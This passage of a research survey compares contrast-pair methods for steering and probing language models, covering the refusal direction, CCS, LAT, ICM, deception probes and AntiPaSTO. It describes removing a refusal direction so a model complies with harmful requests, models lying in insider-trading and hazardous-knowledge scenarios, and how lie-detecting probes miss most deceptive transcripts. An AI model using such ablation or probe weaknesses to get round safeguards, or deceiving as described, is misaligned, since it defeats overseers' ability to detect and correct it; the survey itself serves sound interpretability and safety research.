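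The best-known example with unmatched groups is the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The harmful requests were not edited versions of the harmless ones, so the method had no matched pairs to use.

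Unmatched groups usually differ in several ways, and the vector can contain all of these differences. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made an "unsafe" vector from two unmatched groups of responses, one rated most unsafe and the other rated safe. To find out what the vector contained, they then paired each activation from an unsafe response with the most similar activation from a safe one, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the differences into components. Some components related to rejecting requests, and removing them from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

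Researchers still commonly describe pairs as a requirement. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) lists CAA and three other methods that rely on contrasting samples, and calls this an inherent limitation of existing methods. Most steering methods need examples with and without the behaviour, but the refusal direction shows that these examples don't have to come in matched pairs.

### Comparisons that keep or ignore the partners

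*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) comes close to testing pairing directly. Im and Li steered Llama 2 7B Chat with four kinds of vector, all computed from the same layer and the same multiple-choice pairs. The first came from PCA on the differences within pairs, as in LAT. The second came from PCA on all the activations pooled, which ignores the pairs. The third was the mean difference, and the fourth was the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two sides of the pairs. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the steered model assigned to the intended answer.

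| Behaviour | Mean difference (CAA) | PCA on paired differences | PCA on pooled activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
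| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

(One-boxing is one of the two choices in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.)

In this experiment, the choice of calculation affected the scores far more than the pairing did. Ignoring the partners changed the PCA scores by less than half a point for every behaviour. The mean difference, which also ignores partners, beat PCA on the paired differences by 7 to 29 points.

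The close match between the two PCA methods is only weak evidence that pairing makes little difference, because neither method steered the model well. With either one, the model chose the intended answer about 53% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. For corrigibility, Im and Li plotted the activations and found that the two sides differed in a direction almost perpendicular to the paired PCA vector. Both methods may have found the answer letter instead of the behaviour, because the letter is prominent both in single activations and in the differences between paired ones. Pairing might matter more in data where it allows PCA to find the behaviour.

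Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving the negative activations to their positive partners, as measured by average squared distance. The proof assumes a set of pairs, but the best vector depends only on the two averages. Pairing the same activations more closely would reduce the remaining error without changing the vector.

For probes, the evidence slightly favours pairs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". They scored each probe on a scale where 0 means it did no better than a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers and 1 means it matched a probe trained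 on the correct answers.

| Method | Without contrast pairs | With contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means, with labels | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| CCS | – | 0.54 |
| PCA on paired differences | – | 0.54 |

Excluding two datasets with very noisy scores, contrast pairs improved logistic regression on seven of the remaining nine and made it slightly worse on two. But the probes also read different tokens. Those without pairs read the last token of the prompt, before the model had seen an answer, while those with pairs read the answer token in both texts. The improvement could therefore come from letting the model process a proposed answer, or from giving the probe two activations instead of one. Labels made a bigger difference than pairs did. On the same contrast pairs, logistic regression, which uses labels, scored 0.21 higher than the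 unsupervised CCS.

### LAT against CCS on one model

When Zou and colleagues compared LAT with CCS on DeBERTa, the size of LAT's lead varied widely between datasets. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | CCS | LAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (everyday causes and effects) | 61 | 90 | 29 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82 | 90 | 8 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 67 | 77 | 10 |
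| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 68 | 70 | 2 |
| PIQA (practical ways to reach a goal) | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| Story Cloze (choosing a story's ending) | 86 | 97 | 11 |
| **Average** | **69** | **82** | **13** |

This table doesn't show what caused the gap, because the CCS figures came from the original paper, which used different prompts and token positions. When testing LAT on COPA, for example, Zou and colleagues prompted the model to consider "the amount of plausible reasoning in the scenario" and read the activation at the word "plausible". The methods also differed in how they formed pairs and what they calculated from them.

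The calculation is probably not the main cause, since PCA was two points less accurate than CCS on DeBERTa when Burns and colleagues gave both the same pairs. The prompt and the token position are more likely explanations, but testing them would require running CCS on LAT's activations and LAT on the original CCS activations.

### What a clean test would vary

A clean test of matching would vary only how the two sides relate to each other. It would keep the model, set of prompts, layer, token position, number of texts and balance of answers the same. The table gives the results the algebra predicts.

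| Condition | Mean difference | PCA on differences | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions on both sides, partners kept | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Same questions on both sides, partners shuffled | Identical vector | May change | Should fail |
| Different questions on each side | More noise, but the same vector on average | May change | Should fail |

The researchers would repeat this with different numbers of examples, perhaps 5, 50 and 500, because matching should help the mean difference most when examples are few. They would also need to score each direction as a probe and as a steering vector, and check for side effects. Otherwise, a vector from unmatched texts could appear to work just as well while carrying an extra feature that matched texts would have cancelled.

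## What survived of the aim to find truth without labels

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find true answers in a model's activations when people cannot supply them. The strongest vindication of CCS would require progress on that aim, which a steering vector that makes a model more polite does not provide. Several groups have tried to make such progress, some without labels and others with labels only for questions that people can answer.

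### Where labels enter linear artificial tomography

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies principal component analysis (PCA) to differences between activations. Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised, and its PCA step uses no labels when they look for a concept such as truthfulness. But LAT also requires choosing which end of the resulting line means "true" and which layer to use, and they used labels for both choices.

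They tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using examples from three sources. In one setting, they computed the direction from 50 examples in ARC, a set of science questions, and used 25 more, with labels, to choose the sign and the layer. In another, Llama 2 13B Chat wrote five examples for computing the direction and five for choosing the sign and the layer. In the third, they used six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA for both steps, each paired with a false answer written by the model.

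The table shows the percentage of questions for which Llama 2's chat versions pick the one true answer from a list. Standard scoring takes the answer whose text the model gives the highest probability. In the rating method, the model rates each answer's truthfulness with one of seven fixed phrases.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
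| Rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, ARC examples | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, model's own examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

LAT nearly doubled the average accuracy of standard scoring, but asking the model for a rating achieved just over half of that gain. On the 13B model, LAT with the ARC examples did slightly worse than the rating method. Zou and colleagues attribute the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers it internally represents as false. A less dramatic explanation is that standard scoring measures how likely a sentence is, so it gives popular misconceptions high scores.

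LAT departs only slightly from the aim of finding truth without labels. It uses them to choose the sign, as CCS did, and to choose among 32 layers. The sign is one yes-or-no choice, and the layer amounts to five more. A few easy examples can settle these choices without anyone knowing the answer to a hard question.

However, labels for easy questions cannot show that the direction still tracks truth where people are wrong. A direction for "what a well-informed person would say" agrees with truth on every science question that people can mark, so testing on 25 such questions would not distinguish it from a direction for truth. TruthfulQA is only a partial test, because a direction that tracked popular belief would do badly on it but one that tracked expert belief would do well.

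### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues provided an early test of whether a direction found on easy questions carries over to hard ones that the model gets wrong. Their "quirky" models answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They built 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each.

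The models still represented the right answer when they gave Bob's wrong one. A probe trained on the last layer with correct labels reached an AUC of 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's. Finding the right answer was harder after training only on Alice's easy questions. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, then reached 0.79, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers.

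Probes on middle layers usually gave the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave whatever answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe's accuracy on the easy questions was close to the best.

When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS to Alice's easy questions, it closed 54% of the gap. Because CCS can be fitted without labels, they also fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, which is how its inventors had intended it to work. It then closed only 15% of the gap, even though they used correct labels to settle the sign. PCA on the paired differences fell from 54% to 36%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

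Mallen and colleagues did find one advantage of CCS and PCA. Both rarely switched to reporting the model's output, and their accuracy on easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones well. Mallen and colleagues suggested looking for a method that uses labels but also rarely makes this switch. Their models were artificial, though, because they had been fine-tuned to make errors when a particular name appeared in the prompt. A model that deceives people without being deliberately trained to might represent the truth differently.

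### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained probes to detect deception in a more realistic setting. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on scenarios, such as insider trading, where the model deceives without being told to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe by fitting logistic regression to activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The paper also tried other pairs of instructions, including "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant".

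The pairs have a different role here than in CCS. Logistic regression doesn't subtract one side of a pair from the other, but pairing ensures that the honest and deceptive groups contain the same statements, so the probe cannot separate the groups by topic. Pairing also makes labeling easy, because the researcher knows which instruction each text followed without checking any facts.

But the label then records what the model was told to do, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree in a game where the model sometimes faces a rival. If it lies to the rival at rate d_honest under the honest instruction and d_deceptive under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, then

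agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

For a model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 55% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is ½ (0.95 + 0.55) = 0.75, so a quarter of the labels are wrong about lying. If the model always obeys, the agreement is 1 and every label is correct, but nothing in the training data distinguishes a lie from an instruction to lie. A steering vector has the same problem when a distractor always accompanies the intended behaviour.

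*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared true and false statements after telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did badly on this test and on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on all of them.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight earlier probes in more detail. They had three models answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the harder version of the test, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt, so that the prompt could not give the answer away. This restores the kind of pair that CCS used, with only the answer differing, and many of the probes failed on it.

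They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, so the earlier probes seem to have failed in large part because of their training examples.

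A probe can also fail because it responds to the wording of a lie instead of what the model knows. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four models produced. On most of its datasets, probes trained on pairs of instructions were close to chance when researchers set them to flag 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. One of the probes had an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

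The statement "I do not know the answer" can be a lie after one question and true after another. Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the two cases without using any lies the model had told. They collected 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places, and put the same denial after each. They then subtracted the average activation after the second group from the average after the first to get a "knowledge direction". It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The two groups of questions also differed enough in topic and form for a text classifier to tell them apart 95% of the time.

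This is closer to the aim of CCS than most deception probes are, because it tests whether the model has an answer that it isn't giving. However, it detects only that the model has such an answer, and someone would still have to extract it.

Other researchers have tried to solve the problem with more labels. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained its probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. Even good probes can miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts when set to flag 1% of neutral turns. High accuracy also does not identify a single direction for deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded it, depending on the model. Roger had similarly found 20 directions that worked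 for CCS.

### Labels that predict one another

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, returned to its original aim in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which he co-wrote. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, rather than for a direction in the activations.

ICM gives a labelled dataset D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

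To calculate P, the researcher shows the model all the labelled examples except one and records the log probability it gives to the missing label. P is the total of these log probabilities over all the examples, so it is high when the model can predict each label from the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between P and I.

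The paper illustrates this with four claims in two opposing pairs. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and the other says that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code and the reverse. There are 16 ways to mark four claims true or false. The rule against contradictions leaves four, because exactly one claim in each pair can be true. Preferring labels that are easier to predict from one another leaves the two in which honesty and correct code get the same label. These two sets of labels are exact opposites, and CCS cannot choose between them. ICM can, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned, and the model assigns a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless: True".

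Nobody can score every possible set of labels for a large dataset, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely given the others, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

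The table compares accuracy in per cent. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels or, for Alpaca, on ordinary human judgements.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (checking solutions to school mathematics) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (judging single answers) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca (choosing the more helpful and harmless reply) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
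| Author's gender, from blog posts | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The CCS figures already use the best layer and the better of the two signs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ICM's score, because CCS fits a linear probe and ICM fine-tunes the whole model or adds trainable matrices to it.

The gender task is the most relevant to the original aim. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time, but the correct answers were on record. ICM reached 80%, so it brought out an ability that those annotators' labels could not have supplied. Tasks like this are one way to provide the tests of superhuman knowledge that Burns found lacking in 2022.

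The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM, trained a model on those labels to score replies, and used the scores to train the assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

Consistency, the central idea of CCS, has a smaller role in ICM. Without the rule against contradictions, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search nearly always ended with the same label on every example. The researchers credit most of the success to how well the labels predict one another. They argue that this answers Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features besides knowledge are consistent.

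It answers the objection only in part. ICM would reject labels chosen by a coin flip for each question, because they are consistent but don't predict one another. But the opinions of a political party are consistent and also predict one another very well. ICM finds whichever concept is most natural to the model for the task, and it failed completely when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun. That failure is reasonable, because nothing in the task pointed to the sun, but ICM would also fail to find truth if truth were the less natural concept. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point in theory, proving that such methods succeed when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data.

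### Stress tests in 2026

Canavan and colleagues examined how well label-free methods work with prominent distractors, unbalanced data and questions without a clear answer. One of the team, Fabien Roger, had criticised CCS in 2023 and later worked on ICM. They used bootstrapped few-shot prompting instead of ICM. This takes less compute: a model labels examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

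Distractors and imbalance affected many of the newer methods as they had CCS and PCA. When the researchers asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting, the approach closest to ICM, was the exception. Like most of the other methods, though, it labeled political statements by their political leaning, another natural distractor, instead of their accuracy.

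For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that a method was about equally confident on both. Every method without labels for the task itself stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. In their summary, they report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

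This result is a problem for Burns's plan to distinguish a model's beliefs from human opinion by using questions that no person can answer. The plan works only if a method's scores are uncertain when they should be, but here the methods gave confident scores on questions that have no factual answer.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 random probes or PCA directions, on the theory that at least some would track truth. The other added labels from the easy task of comparing two numbers, either during training or when weighting the directions. Combining PCA directions avoided the political distractor but not the one in the news comments. The remedies sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably on all the tests.

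### Two words in place of labels

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) proposes a steering method that shares the motivation of CCS. He argues that CCS meets most of his requirements but can only observe a model, whereas his method changes the model's behavior. The only human input to the method's training signal is a choice of two words, such as "honest" and "dishonest".

The method inserts the words into template sentences to make 800 contrast pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and end before the model replies. The model might then reply "Paris" to one and "Berlin" to the other, so Clark reasons that the difference between the activations must contain information about which reply will follow.

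CAA would average these differences. AntiPaSTO instead trains a small addition to the model's weights, with a dial that can be set to +1 or −1. Let d be the original difference between the honest and dishonest activations, and let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference at the two settings. The main part of the loss is the product

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

where a cosine of −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions. Training tries to make the product negative. If one setting moves the difference along d with a cosine of 0.8 and the other moves it against d with −0.8, the product is −0.64. Other terms keep the text coherent and make the model's preferences change in a consistent order.

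Swapping the two settings does not change the product, so the loss cannot be used to tell which one means "honest". CCS has the same ambiguity, and Clark resolves it with a small validation set.

He trained on these simple pairs and tested on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty is one of several competing values. His measure, Steering F1, rewards changes in the intended direction and penalises changes in the opposite direction or on unrelated questions. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a carefully written prompt, 4.5 for a simple prompt and 0 for activation addition (ActAdd). It beat both prompts on five of the six values he tried, although the scores varied a lot between training runs. Models above 4 billion parameters needed extra tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B was hard to steer even then.

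Steering has large side effects. On Gemma-3-1B, it changed the answers to 29.9% of the honesty questions, but also to 47.0% of the control questions, which covered topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours. The simple prompt changed 13.4% of the control answers. Results from another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which show how strongly it favours the labelled answer at each steering setting, raise the same concern.

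| Questions | −1 | 0 | +1 | Change from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Arbitrary preferences | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The method may have learned something broader than honesty, because arbitrary preferences shifted twice as much as the honesty answers did. A more honest model might well give more correct answers in mathematics, but honesty doesn't explain the larger shift in preferences.

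Choosing the words is a form of supervision, because it determines which side of every pair is which. Clark compares it to labelling the centres of two groups instead of each member. Zou and colleagues called their steering "fully unsupervised" in a similar sense, although it relied on instructions to give truthful and untruthful answers. This is weaker than ordinary labelling because nobody has to know the answer to any question. Someone could write "You are honest" before a question that no person can answer, which is the case CCS was meant for.

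But the method relies on the model's sense of "honest", which the model learned from human writing. On a question where people are mistaken, an honest character in that writing would sincerely give the mistaken answer. So with these two words, the method may find either what the model has worked out or what a sincere person would say. Clark's dilemmas can't show which, because they test which values a model acts on, not whether it reveals facts that people don't know.

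### The nearest heir to contrast-consistent search

Of the methods that followed contrast-consistent search, internal coherence maximisation is the closest to it in aim. It looks for correct answers without labels, and its inventors tested it on a task where people do badly. It also made the most progress, with results close to those from correct labels on three tasks. It still compares opposite claims, but it uses the labels a model would give them instead of the activations they produce.

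LAT is closer in technique to the work of Burns and colleagues, because it also looks for truthfulness by applying PCA to differences between activations. Like CCS, AntiPaSTO trains on contrast pairs with a loss that rewards opposites, but it uses them to change behaviour. The strongest evidence that label-free methods can work comes from a method that doesn't subtract activations, so it supports Burns's aim much more than his use of contrast pairs.
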